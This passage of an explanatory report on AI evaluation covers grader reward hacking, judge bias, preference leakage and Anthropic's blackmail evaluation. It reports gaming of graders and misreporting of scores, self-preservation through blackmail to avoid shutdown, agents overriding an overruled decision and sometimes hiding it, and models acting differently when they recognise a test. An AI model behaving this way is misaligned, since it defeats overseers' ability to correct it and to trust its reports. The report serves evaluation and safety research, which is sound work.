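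Scores have risen well above their 2025 level. In May 2026 Ai2 listed Grok 4.20 at 82.9%, Gemini 3 Flash Preview at 78.0% and GPT-5.5 at 75.9%, while the leading Claude models scored between 54.3% and 58.6%. Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark*, a leaderboard from an independent testing company, ranks Grok 4.3 first at 83.3%.

The order differs from the company's general ranking of models. Claude Opus 4.7 was only three points behind GPT-5.5 on the general index but at least 17 behind it on IFBench. Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis told Ai2 that most laboratories don't concentrate on complex instruction following and that progress in coding rarely improves it, which could explain the low scores. The high scores could come from greater general skill, practice with constraints like those in IFTrain, or training on the 58 types themselves, but the scores alone aren't enough to tell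 which.

Some published studies have trained models with the benchmark in mind. According to *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026), the training set released with IFBench contains 95,373 prompts with constraints from IFEval and IFTrain. Li and colleagues sampled 2,000 instructions from IFBench's training material for some of their models. As an experiment, Goldstein and colleagues added IFBench-style constraints to one of their training mixtures. Wei and colleagues were more cautious and trained their instruction-following models only on the 29 IFTrain constraint types, reserving the 58 IFBench types for evaluation.

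An evaluator could test whether a high score depends on familiar checks by writing several dozen more constraint types and keeping their checking programs private. The new types might be harder, so the evaluator would also need to test models known not to have trained on the original 58. If a high-scoring model's score dropped much more than theirs, training on the public checkers would be a likely reason. Some of the new checks should also examine the answer itself, which usually requires a language model as the grader.

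## Rubric graders: one grader for both reward and score

A grader can judge the content of a reply, but it sometimes accepts wrong answers. If the same grader supplies the reward during training and later scores the finished model, the model may learn to give wrong answers that the grader accepts, and the score will count them as correct.

### How training finds a grader's mistakes

Most of the studies below train with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which compares several attempts at the same task. If attempt *i* earns the reward r_i, the update gives it the weight

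A_i = (r_i − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

Suppose a model gives eight wrong answers to a hard question and the grader accepts one of them. The accepted answer gets a weight of about +2.6, the same as a correct answer would have received in its place. The others get about −0.4 each, so the update makes the accepted mistake more likely.

Training can reinforce a mistake that the judge accepts only if the model already makes that mistake occasionally. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) uses this to predict exploitation before training starts. It measures how often a judge accepts a given string, such as a stock opening phrase, as the correct answer across 471 mathematics problems, and how often the starting model produces strings of that kind. Acceptance rates differ widely between judges. One judge, xVerify, accepted each string on at most 0.4% of the problems.

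Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of such errors and describe what happens when a model finds one. One judge tended to accept replies that merely opened like reasoning, and after a model was trained against it, 94% of the model's outputs were "Thought Process:". With another judge, five of ten training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

This can happen even when a model has no information about its grader, but some models do reason about graders. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that in about 0.1% of training episodes, the model speculated about how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the task's intent. In a preliminary look at the model's internal activity, Anthropic found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled episodes, but considers some of them benign.

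### What the same grader does to the measured gain

Let *c* be the share of a model's answers that are correct, and let *x* be the share of all its answers that are wrong but that the training grader accepts. Let *f* be the chance that the evaluation grader also accepts one of those wrong answers.

Assume that the evaluation grader accepts every correct answer, and that it rejects every wrong answer that the training grader rejects. The score is then

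S = c + fx,

and if *f* stays constant during training, the measured gain is

ΔS = Δc + fΔx.

The real improvement is Δc, so the bias is fΔx. Suppose training raises *c* from 0.40 to 0.50 and *x* from 0.02 to 0.18:

| Evaluation grader | f | Score before | Score after | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The training grader itself | 1 | 42% | 68% | 26 points |
| One that accepts half of the same wrong answers | 0.5 | 41% | 59% | 18 points |
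| One that accepts none of them | 0 | 40% | 50% | 10 points |

The model has improved by 10 points in every row. Before training, the training grader accepted only one wrong answer in 30 (0.02 out of 0.60), so inspecting it then would have raised little concern. After training, it accepts more than one in three (0.18 out of 0.50). The grader has not changed, but the model now gives it different wrong answers.

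Real graders also reject some correct answers. If the evaluation grader rejects a share *m* of them, the measured gain becomes (1 − m)Δc + fΔx. With *m* at 10%, the real improvement of 10 points counts as 9. Training can also teach a model to phrase correct answers the way the grader expects, which lowers *m* and raises the score even if *c* stays the same.

An evaluator can estimate *f* by having experts identify wrong answers from the trained model that the training grader accepted, then counting how many the evaluation grader also accepts. These answers have to come from the trained model because the untrained model makes different mistakes.

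*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (Hou, 2026) describes an accidental case of *f* = 1. Hou trained a small model on school mathematics with a reward that checked only the format of the answer. The validation code reused this reward and reported an accuracy near 100% at all 80 steps. When Hou checked the answers themselves, the two trained models had accuracies of 26.0% and 22.5%.

### Weak and strong graders for medical and science questions

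A rubric grader's mistakes are usually less obvious. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, Scale AI, May 2026) measured how models learn to exploit them during training. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical questions and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science questions. For each subject, one run used a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and the other used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B.

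A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which was not used in training, graded the same answers against the same rubrics. On answers from the untrained model, the weak grader gave credit that the panel's majority denied on 10.3% of the medical criteria and 19.8% of the science criteria. The strong grader did so on 4.8% and 5.5%, respectively.

Every 25 training steps, the team tested the model on 300 questions per subject. They looked for newly credited criteria, which the training grader credited at this check but not at the previous one. A new credit counted as an error if all three panel members rejected it. Because a rubric can give some criteria more weight than others, the exploitation rate is

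weight of the new credits that the whole panel rejects / weight of all new credits.

| Training grader | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | stayed between 15% and 21% | stayed between 19% and 28% |

Larger models were no less prone to exploiting the grader. When versions with 14 and 32 billion parameters trained on the medical questions with the weak grader, the exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

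The exploitation rate differs from the *x* in the formula because it covers individual criteria rather than whole answers, and only the credits gained since the last check. It could also rise if real improvements became rarer while the number of errors stayed the same. The scores are better evidence of bias. The weak grader's score rose steeply in both subjects, while the panel's score rose much less and then levelled off. With the strong grader, the two scores stayed close together.

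Mahmoud and colleagues also tested the medical models on HealthBench, which grades health conversations against physician-written rubrics. The model trained with the weak grader peaked at 29.3% after 200 steps and fell to 27.7% by step 450, losing a quarter of its improvement. The other model reached 31.9% at step 350 and stayed near that level. A developer who watched only the weak grader's score would have trained well past the peak.

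The team had OpenAI models sort 53,447 errors from the four runs by type. In 36% of them, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some. For example, a criterion might require a drug's dose and its main side effect, and the answer might give only the dose. In 35%, the grader credited something that the answer implied or left out. In the remaining 29%, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. The weak grader made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but in almost the same proportions. If graders of different quality tend to fail in the same ways, *f* may be well above zero even after a developer changes graders. The similar proportions are not enough to establish this, because two graders can make the same kind of mistake on different answers.

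The panel makes mistakes too. The team compared the graders with about 3,200 expert judgments in each subject, using macro-F1, a measure of agreement that gives passes and fails equal weight. The panel's unanimous verdicts scored 80.5 in medicine and 80.3 in science, compared with 80.2 and 80.1 for the strong training grader and 76.3 and 74.5 for the weak one. The evidence against the weak grader is therefore fairly good, but when the panel rejects a credit that the strong grader gave, it is less clear which is right. Each result also comes from a single training run.

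The panel used the same rubrics as the training, a problem that even a perfect grader would not have fixed. With the rubrics, the panel preferred the medical model trained with the strong grader to the untrained model on 85.8% of questions. When the same three judges compared answers without a rubric, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, completeness improved by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

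About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, so long answers that mentioned everything scored well. An answer that satisfies the rubric counts as correct even if readers are worse off, so this error is part of *c* in the formula, and setting *f* to zero does not remove it.

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that needs no second grader. They showed the model the rubric, collected its answers, and measured how much less likely the model was to write those answers without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the model learns to do unprompted what the rubric asks. The measure tracked the panel's score in all four runs, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. With the weak grader, the gap stopped shrinking at about the time the panel's score peaked. The method cannot detect a bad rubric because it uses the rubric as its standard.

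### Can a cheap grader be good enough?

Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) are less worried about weak graders in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical, legal and financial questions, using 12 training graders. Three reference graders that had not supplied training rewards, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, scored the results. The team also measured how well each training grader agreed with the reference graders on a fixed set of answers, using F1, where 1 is full agreement.

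Graders that agreed better with the references did not reliably produce better models. On the full set of medical questions, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 46% after training with Grok 4.20 as the grader, 45% with the inexpensive Gemma 4 26B, and 37% with GPT-OSS-20B, although GPT-OSS-20B agreed with the references better than Grok 4.20 did.

Very weak graders did make models worse. LFM2 24B, with an agreement of 0.54 on the hard medical questions, left the smallest model well below its starting score. Qwen3 8B also left a model below its starting score, even though the grader's agreement was about 0.76, the same as Gemma 4 26B's. When Qwen3 8B trained the 8-billion-parameter model, it was grading a model that had started as a copy of itself. It may be unusually easy for a model to produce answers that its copy accepts, but Plesner and colleagues did not test this.

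Averaged over all the tests, training with Gemma 4 26B as the grader scored within one point of training with the best available grader, and grading cost 98.8% less than it would have with the reference graders. The team chose this grader after seeing the results, so another developer may not do as well with it. The simpler rule of choosing the cheapest grader with at least 80% accuracy against the references lost 2.7 points on average but 6.2 on the full medical set.

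The two studies are compatible because they measure different things. Plesner and colleagues estimate Δc from a model's improvement according to graders it was not trained against. Mahmoud and colleagues also measure how far the training grader overstates the improvement, which depends on Δx. A cheap grader can provide useful rewards even if its scores overstate the improvement. Even with GPT-4o-mini as the training grader, the model ended above its starting score on HealthBench. The results support using a cheap grader for the reward, provided that a different one produces the score. Plesner and colleagues acknowledge that their reference graders may share biases.

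### Which errors do harm

Hou deliberately degraded a checker to separate two kinds of error. Hou trained a one-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and always measured the result with the intact checker. Before training, the model solved 18.3% of the test problems when given three worked examples.

| Reward during training | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 44.4% |
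| Correct verdicts, with 10% reversed at random | 42.1% and 45.9% in two runs |
| Format of the answer only | 26.0% and 22.5% in two runs |

The random reversals did no measurable damage. Let η be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let ε be the chance that the verdict flips. The expected reward is

(1 − 2ε)η + ε.

As long as ε is below one half, correct answers earn more reward on average than incorrect ones, so the updates still point in the right direction. The model cannot learn to cause random errors, because no feature of its answers makes them more likely, but it can learn to cause format errors. The model trained on format alone used the right format 97% of the time.

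Random errors matter more when a grader selects answers than when it trains a model. Choosing the best of 32 answers gave 77.2% accuracy with a perfect checker, but 53.1% when 10% of the verdicts were reversed, because a single false acceptance can cause a wrong answer to be chosen.

Gupta and Joshi found a similar pattern across their 58 studies, where a grader's error rate mattered less than whether the model could learn to trigger the errors.

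| Kind of error | Usual effect on training | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Slower learning | With rewards reversed on 40% of questions, a Qwen model reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% without errors |
| Rejects a type of correct answer | Slower learning and sometimes a lower final score | A model learned to answer in Chinese because the checker rejected English |
| Accepts wrong answers that the model cannot learn to produce | Little change, or a gradual loss | Lax unit tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points but hardly changed accuracy on held-out tests |
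| Accepts wrong answers that the model can learn to produce | A plateau or collapse | A checker that accepted wrong answers containing "python" left accuracy at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker |

There are exceptions. A Llama model collapsed when only 30% of its rewards were reversed, and another model never exploited a trigger that worked only half the time.

Harm to training also differs from harm to measurement. With the lax unit tests, the share of wrong programs that passed did not grow over 800 training steps. In the formula, *x* was above zero but Δx was close to zero, so those tests would overstate the model's level without distorting its gain. Errors that the model can learn to trigger are the worst for both, because they misdirect training and raise the score.

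This evidence is narrow. Of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of verification for agents, although the *Arctic-SWE* comparison of original and stricter unit tests comes close. A grader probably has more chances to make mistakes on an agent's long record of actions than on a single answer.

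### Graders from the same family

A developer can lower *f* by choosing an evaluation grader that makes different mistakes, just as someone testing whether a model follows exact instructions can keep the checking programs out of training. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), for example, a large Qwen model supplied the rewards for a smaller Qwen model learning to act as a caregiver, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored the result. The team also had DeepSeek-V3.2 regrade some of the trained model's replies, in case the training had favoured a style that only Qwen models rate highly.

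Graders from different families can still make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judges were worth only about two independent votes. Under the usual formula for n equally correlated voters, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), this corresponds to a correlation ρ of about 0.44 between their errors. In another study they describe, a model trained with reasoning judges learned to write answers that also fooled the separate, stronger judge used as the standard. The model won 89.6% of its comparisons on a creative-writing test.

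Estimates of how much judges favour models from their own family vary. *INFUSE* (2026) had three judges from different developers grade 2,996 attempts by agents that had to resist malicious instructions planted in their data. Compared with the other two judges, GPT-4o-mini was 2.4 percentage points more lenient with agents from its own family than with other agents. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) found a bias of at most 1.5 points on a ten-point scale and calls it mild, but a 1.5-point bias would be larger than the entire real improvement in the worked example.

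A grader's constant preference for one model family affects comparisons between developers, but it cancels out of the difference between one model's scores before and after training. This may help explain a result in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026), which improved a research agent by rewriting its prompts. The original judge was too lenient in seven of its nine disagreements with a human about whether a source supported a claim. But on 12 held-out tasks, the improvement was larger with Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge (0.129) than with the original judges (0.069). The original judge's leniency may also have left less room for the score to rise.

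Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested what happens when training and evaluation share a grader. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with each of five graders, then used one of them, GPT-4o-mini, to score the resulting models on HealthBench. The model trained with GPT-4o-mini came first at 33.9%, but the one trained with DeepSeek-V3.1 was only 0.1 points behind.

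The team then trained a model with GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1 as joint graders, giving more weight to the more confident grader and ignoring answers on which the two strongly disagreed. A wrong answer now earned a clear reward only if both graders accepted it. This model scored 36.4% on HealthBench, 2.5 points more than the best model trained with one grader. On GPQA Diamond, a science test with an answer key, the lead was only 0.6 points and was not statistically significant. The shared grader or the change of subject could explain the difference between the two leads.

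Liu and colleagues also regraded the saved HealthBench answers with GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from another developer. The ranking remained similar, and the model trained with two graders was still first. Regrading requires no new training. To check for bias in the gain, a developer should compare the size of the improvement under each grader, because the ranking can stay the same while every gain shrinks.

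A grader may be a special case when it is the same model as the one being trained. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined whether a judge's traits pass to a student model through the judge's scores alone. In eight set-ups where traits had transferred, the average measure of transfer was 0.041 when the judge and student were the same model. It was close to zero with an 8-billion-parameter judge, whether from the same family (−0.007) or another one (0.012). For this form of influence, sharing a developer seems to matter much less than being the same model.

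### Preference leakage

Training and evaluation can also be linked when the grader has never supplied a reward. Many developers fine-tune models on answers written by a stronger model. If a model related to the stronger one later acts as the judge, it may score the fine-tuned model higher because their styles are similar. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) named this problem.

They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, and trained separate copies of two smaller models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B, on each set of answers. The three large models then judged pairs of these students on two sets of open-ended questions. For one student, let *a* be its win rate according to the model that wrote its training data, and *b* its win rate according to the other student's teacher. The preference leakage score is the average, over the two students,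 of

(a − b) / (a + b).

If each judge gave its own student 62% of the wins and the other judge gave that student 38%, the score would be 24%. This is about what Li and colleagues found for the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini. They used the same pair to test how the score depends on the relationship between the data's author and the judge:

| Relationship | Average leakage score |
|---|---|
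| The same model | 23.6% |
| The author was itself trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family and series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo | 8.9% |
| Same family but a different series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.8% |

The second row matters most for tracing contamination. The student picked up the judge's style through an intermediate model that had learned from the judge, even though the judge had not written the student's training data. To notice such a link, a developer has to know the ancestry of both the grader and the training data.

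The score was close to zero for the students of GPT-4o and Llama, at −0.1% and 1.7%. These judges may still be biased, because the score measures only how far two judges disagree about the same students and would also be near zero if both had the same bias.

Leakage was 23.6% after the student learned to imitate the teacher's answers, but only 5.2% after DPO (direct preference optimization), where the student learns from the teacher's choices between pairs of answers. DPO is closer than imitation to using a judge's verdicts as a reward, but the study has no reinforcement learning runs like those above. It also used models from 2024, so the exact figures may not apply to current ones.

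Style explains part of the effect. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style while keeping the content, the score for the GPT and Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The judges could not reliably identify answers from their own students, but a small classifier trained for this identified the right student out of three 82% of the time.

That result bears on Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.8. Its predecessor, Opus 4.7, summarised the training transcripts that Anthropic reviewed for worrying behaviour, and scored how well Opus 4.8 followed Anthropic's constitution (the company's statement of how Claude should behave). Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, and a version of Opus 4.7 without the usual refusals investigated Opus 4.8 in about 2,600 automated audit sessions. Models from one developer with a similar training process may share blind spots, so if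 Opus 4.7 approves of its successor's behaviour, both models may be making the same error.

Anthropic acknowledges that the scores may inherit Opus 4.7's biases. It tested whether the judge gave higher marks to work labelled as Claude's and concluded that self-preference was not a large influence. But this test detects only favouritism that depends on the label. The judges in the preference leakage study favoured their student models without recognising them, so a judge could pass Anthropic's test and still favour a related model.

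Outside evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute and the company Andon Labs reduce the concern, although they covered fewer scenarios. The criticism is a reason for less confidence in the assessment, but it is not evidence that Opus 4.8 behaves worse than Anthropic reports. Anthropic could address it by having other developers' models regrade the same transcripts, then asking people to review the cases where the models disagree and a random sample of those where they agree.

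## Anthropic's blackmail test: training on a safety evaluation

Anthropic also tests whether its models will do harm when they have a motive and an opportunity. A model may pass such a test only because it trained on similar scenarios, and the company may then release it even though it still behaves badly in other situations. In 2026 Anthropic published experiments on this problem, using a test in which a model can use blackmail to prevent its shutdown.

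### The evaluation

The agentic misalignment evaluation gives an AI agent a goal and an unethical way to reach it. In the best-known scenario, the agent handles email at a fictional company. It learns from the messages that the company is about to wipe it and that Kyle, the executive in charge, is having an affair. It can threaten to expose him, or do its work and accept the decision.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes two further groups of scenarios, in which the agent can sabotage a competing AI's research or frame a user for serious crimes. Researchers call such scenarios honeypots because they tempt the agent to misbehave. All the leading models in the original blackmail study, including other companies' models, were surprisingly likely to do so. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time, according to *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's short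 summary of the later experiments. Anthropic says it has never seen Claude do anything comparably bad in real use.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) give the full account in *Teaching Claude Why*. They note that nearly all the safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of chats without tools. They think a model in an unfamiliar agent scenario falls back on what it learned from internet text, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

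### Training on similar scenarios

In their first attempt to reduce misalignment, Kutasov and colleagues had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios with the same structure as the test, then trained copies of Sonnet 4 to imitate good responses to them. They averaged the misalignment rate over the blackmail, sabotage and framing scenarios, so a rate of 3% could mean 3% in each group or 9% in one and none in the other two. Before this training, Sonnet 4's rate was 22%.

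The first training set contained about 10,000 transcripts, or 30 million tokens (word fragments). A language model had removed every transcript in which the assistant did what the scenario tempted it to do. The remaining transcripts all showed the right behaviour in situations very similar to the test, but the rate fell only to 15%. The team also tried choosing transcripts with the preference model that scores Claude's replies in ordinary training, which worked even less well.

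The team then added instructions to Claude's prompt while it wrote the responses, for example to oppose deception and to admit uncertainty about the right course. They deleted these instructions before training. The new responses more often explained why the unethical option was wrong, whereas the earlier ones had often ignored it. Training on the best version cut the rate to about 3%. The team repeated some of these measurements with 8,000 transcripts per set and got similar results, so set size does not explain the difference. Enlarging the improved set from about 29 million to 85 million tokens cut the rate to about 1%.

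### Training on advice instead

Another training set put the user, not the AI, in the difficult position. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks how far to let automated defences act without human approval. Claude discusses the trade-offs but declines to name a threshold, because the decision belongs to the grid's operators, its leadership and perhaps its regulators. In these transcripts, the assistant gives advice and has no opportunity to blackmail or sabotage anyone.

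Only 3 million tokens of this material achieved the same improvement on the test as 85 million tokens of near-copies.

| Training data added to Sonnet 4 | Average misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test, with the model's own acceptable responses | 15% |
| Scenarios like the test, with ethical reasoning in the responses | about 3% |
| The same, enlarged to 85 million tokens | about 1% |
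| Advice to users, without the final rewriting of responses | 19% |
| Advice to users, full version | about 1% |

In the final rewrite, Claude revised each response to fit the relevant part of its constitution. Without this step, the advice material hardly helped. Being unlike the test is therefore not enough to make material effective. The quality of the responses mattered a great deal for both kinds of material.

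The two kinds of training did differ on a separate automated assessment, in which an auditor model plays the user, invents the results of the agent's tool calls and steers the conversation towards one of several hundred possible problems. Another model then scores the transcript. The advice-trained model had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour, ahead of Sonnet 4 and the models trained on the smaller and larger sets of near-copies. Kutasov and colleagues give the scores only in a chart but state that training on data close to the test did not reduce misalignment on these held-out measures.

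This comparison is the main evidence that the advice taught the model something more general. It comes from an older version of the assessment. Anthropic also usually uses a Claude model as the judge, which may share errors with the tested model.

The advice set was not entirely independent of the blackmail test either. To generate it, the team gave Claude a summary of the behaviour that worried them, a willingness to take extreme action in its own interest. They also compared many versions of their datasets by their results on the honeypots, which can fit the training to the test much as tuning a harness on benchmark tasks does. This matters less for the 21-point improvement than for small differences, such as the one between 1% and 2% when the team left out a revision of the prompts. They say that difference is within the margin of error.

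Training that was even less like the test also helped. The team trained models on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well, none of them about blackmail. With a large set of both, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. These figures cover only the blackmail scenario and models with little other safety training, so they are not comparable with the averages in the table. Models that began with the documents also kept their lead through later reinforcement learning.

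In a final experiment, the team added tool definitions and more varied instructions to ordinary chat environments. The tasks never required the tools, but the models improved slightly faster on the honeypots. The added tools made the training look a little more like the test, though the training still didn't include anything like the test's dilemmas.

### What a low score can prove

Kutasov and colleagues call training on data similar to the test risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without much reducing it. Anthropic treats blackmail in the test as a sign of a broader problem, that a model may do serious harm when its goal seems to require it. If training stops the blackmail without fixing the broader problem, developers lose a warning of it.

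A developer who sees a low misalignment rate wants to know whether the model has improved broadly or only in situations like the test. The odds of a broad improvement after seeing the score are

prior odds × P(low rate | broad improvement) / P(low rate | narrow improvement).

Suppose a broad improvement and a narrow one start out equally likely, and a broad improvement produces a low rate nine times in ten. If the model has not trained on anything like the test, a narrow improvement elsewhere might produce a low rate only one time in ten, so a low rate makes the odds nine to one in favour of a broad improvement. If the model has trained on near-copies of the test, a narrow improvement will also produce a low rate about nine times in ten. The odds then stay even, so the developer can't use the score to determine which explanation is right.

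By the same reasoning, direct training is harmless in some cases. When the fault is narrow, such as one known jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training), Kutasov and colleagues think it makes sense to train on the exact situation that matters. New variants of that jailbreak are then a fair test, as long as the developer claims only to have fixed that jailbreak.

### The models that had this training

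According to Kutasov and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 are the only released models that were trained on scenarios like the test. Sonnet 4.5 took a deceptive action only twice in about 52,000 prompts from the evaluation. However, the prompts were variants of only a few scenarios, so the result shows much less about unfamiliar situations than it appears to.

Kutasov and colleagues report that in situations far from its training, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or either of the Claude 4.6 models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5 says the model never trained on prompts resembling the honeypots. Opus 4.5 did train on requests from users who could solve a problem by unethical means.

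That pattern fits the experiments on Sonnet 4, but it is weaker evidence than they are because many other things changed between the models. Sonnet 4.5 also improved on its predecessor by more than 50% in the automated assessment, which covers far more than blackmail. Haiku 4.5 did better still, and was Anthropic's best model on the overall measure until Opus 4.5. So training near the test did not stop either model from improving broadly, but it did make their blackmail scores poor evidence of that improvement.

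In a short summary, Anthropic says that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has achieved a perfect score on the evaluation. For Haiku 4.5, this claim deserves little weight because the model had trained on similar scenarios and the *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* did not report full results for the expanded evaluation. In a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, Anthropic explained that the model had often recognised the scenarios as tests, and that the company did not trust its behaviour there to show how it would act in real extreme situations. The perfect scores of later models are better evidence because those models did not train on near-copies. However, the blackmail scenario has become famous, and later models' training data may include descriptions of it.

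New scenarios avoid both problems, at least at first. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models in a fictional AI laboratory. The agent has objected to an experiment and its manager has overruled it, but the agent has the access needed to interfere. In 20 attempts per model, Claude Opus 4.6 blocked or changed the experiment without permission 13 times, Opus 4.5 eight times and Opus 4.7 twice. The Claude models always told the team what they had done. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered 19 times and hid it 11 times.

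Openly stopping an experiment is much less serious than blackmail, so these results do not contradict the perfect scores. But they show that a model can pass the blackmail test and still override the people it works for. The rates are a poor basis for ranking models, because Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that provoke misbehaviour and developed this one mainly with Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They did not test Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5, so their results cannot show whether training on scenarios similar to the old test made those two models less prepared for a new one.

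### Did the training teach models to recognise tests?

A model that learns to recognise a safety test might behave well only when it thinks it is in one. Sonnet 4.5 mentioned tests more often than its predecessors. In about 13% of the transcripts from the automated assessment, it refused or objected on the grounds that it was being tested. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave an early version of the model its own scenarios about replacement. The model said it was in an evaluation 16.6% of the time, compared with 3.5% for Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Opus 4.1. But when the institute asked the models directly whether a situation was a test, Sonnet 4.5 did about as well as earlier models. Training may therefore have made the model bring up the idea of a test more often without making it better at detecting one.

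Some observations point to the safety training. Anthropic found similar remarks in Sonnet 4.5's training transcripts, mostly in environments about high-stakes behaviour by agents. In one transcript, the model noted that the scenario tested whether it would falsify financial documents to preserve itself. Anthropic also found that the model's internal features associated with fake or fictional material became more active on honeypot prompts as training went on.

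Anthropic then suppressed such features while the model worked, to see whether it would behave worse when less inclined to treat the situation as a test. The researchers suppressed 14 directions in the model's internal activity, one at a time, and the last column gives the range across them.

| Scenarios | How often Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a test | Misaligned actions, normally | Misaligned actions with a feature suppressed |
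|---|---|---|---|
| 100 honeypots very similar to its training | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9% |
| 50 research sabotage prompts | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent |
| Framing someone for financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the honeypots closest to Sonnet 4.5's training, suppressing the direction with the largest effect produced misaligned actions at close to Sonnet 4's normal rate of about 11%. Suppressing most of the other directions produced rates of 5% or less. Suppressing ten random features caused no misaligned actions, so disturbing the model's activity does not by itself explain the effect. On research sabotage, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more than 40% of the time. Sonnet 4.5 stayed far below that even with its recognition of tests suppressed, so most of its improvement there did not depend on recognising the test, as far as this method can show.

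None of this establishes that the model recognised the tests because they resembled its training scenarios. The model mentioned tests most often on the honeypots and the sabotage prompts, and the training scenarios also included chances to sabotage a rival AI. But those prompts may have been less believable than the ones about financial crimes. Anthropic says only that it expects a connection with its broader safety training, which covered behaviours similar to some of those in the tests.

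Reinforcement learning may reward remarks about being tested along with the good behaviour. Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests models for deception, found that in at least some cases Sonnet 4.5 was more likely to be honest when it identified a test in its reasoning. If that also happened in training, attempts that mentioned a test would have received higher rewards on average, and the updates would have made such remarks more common. This is a conjecture, and neither Apollo nor Anthropic has tested it.

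Opus 4.5 provides a partial check, because Anthropic removed from its training the honeypot-like prompts and other material that it suspected of encouraging the model to recognize tests. An early version mentioned tests less often than Sonnet 4.5, but the rate rose during training and ended at about the same level. A model can therefore reach a high rate without training on near-copies of the test. Anthropic hypothesizes that it had taught Opus 4.5 to think about the motives behind a prompt, which can include testing. Suppressing recognition of tests had less effect on Opus 4.5 than on Sonnet 4.5, though the two experiments differed in their details. Blackmail increased slightly, and results in the sabotage and framing scenarios did not change. Anthropic no longer relies on these scenarios as its main evidence about agentic misalignment.

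Models can also recognise a test without mentioning it. Zvi's blog post *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's finding that Opus 4.6 mentions tests less often than Opus 4.5 but can often distinguish them from real use. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions tests significantly more often than earlier models, with only modest effects on its behaviour so far. Counting how often a model mentions tests is therefore an unreliable way to learn what a particular kind of training has taught it.

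A controlled experiment would compare two copies of a model, one trained on near-duplicates of the test and the other on advice, with training responses of equal quality. Researchers could give both copies unfamiliar scenarios and count how often each mentions a test, then suppress the related internal features and measure how much its behaviour changes. If the copy trained on near-duplicates mentioned a test more often and behaved worse under suppression by a larger margin, the resemblance between training and test would be the likely cause.

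## Lineage graphs: tracing contamination through derived datasets

Anthropic could name the models that had trained on scenarios like its blackmail test because it had put together the training data itself. A developer who downloads a public dataset rarely knows as much about it. The dataset may include examples from an older dataset, which may itself draw on an even older one, and one of these sources may be a benchmark. A dataset's lineage is the record of its direct and indirect sources. A lineage graph shows this record as a network, with an arrow from each source to anything made from it.

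### How compilers make one dataset from another

Post-training covers everything that follows a model's initial training on a vast body of text, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Few of the datasets for this stage are entirely new. *OpenDataArena* (2025) describes a platform for comparing them, built at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, and reports that compilers mostly rework existing material. A later paper from the same laboratory, by Li, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Roots*, sorts the methods into five types:

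| Method | What happens to a question | Can a search for the original wording find it? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct inclusion | Compilers copy it | Yes |
| Distillation | It stays the same, but a stronger model writes a new answer with long reasoning | Yes, if the search covers questions separately |
| Fusion | Compilers combine it with material from other sources | Sometimes |
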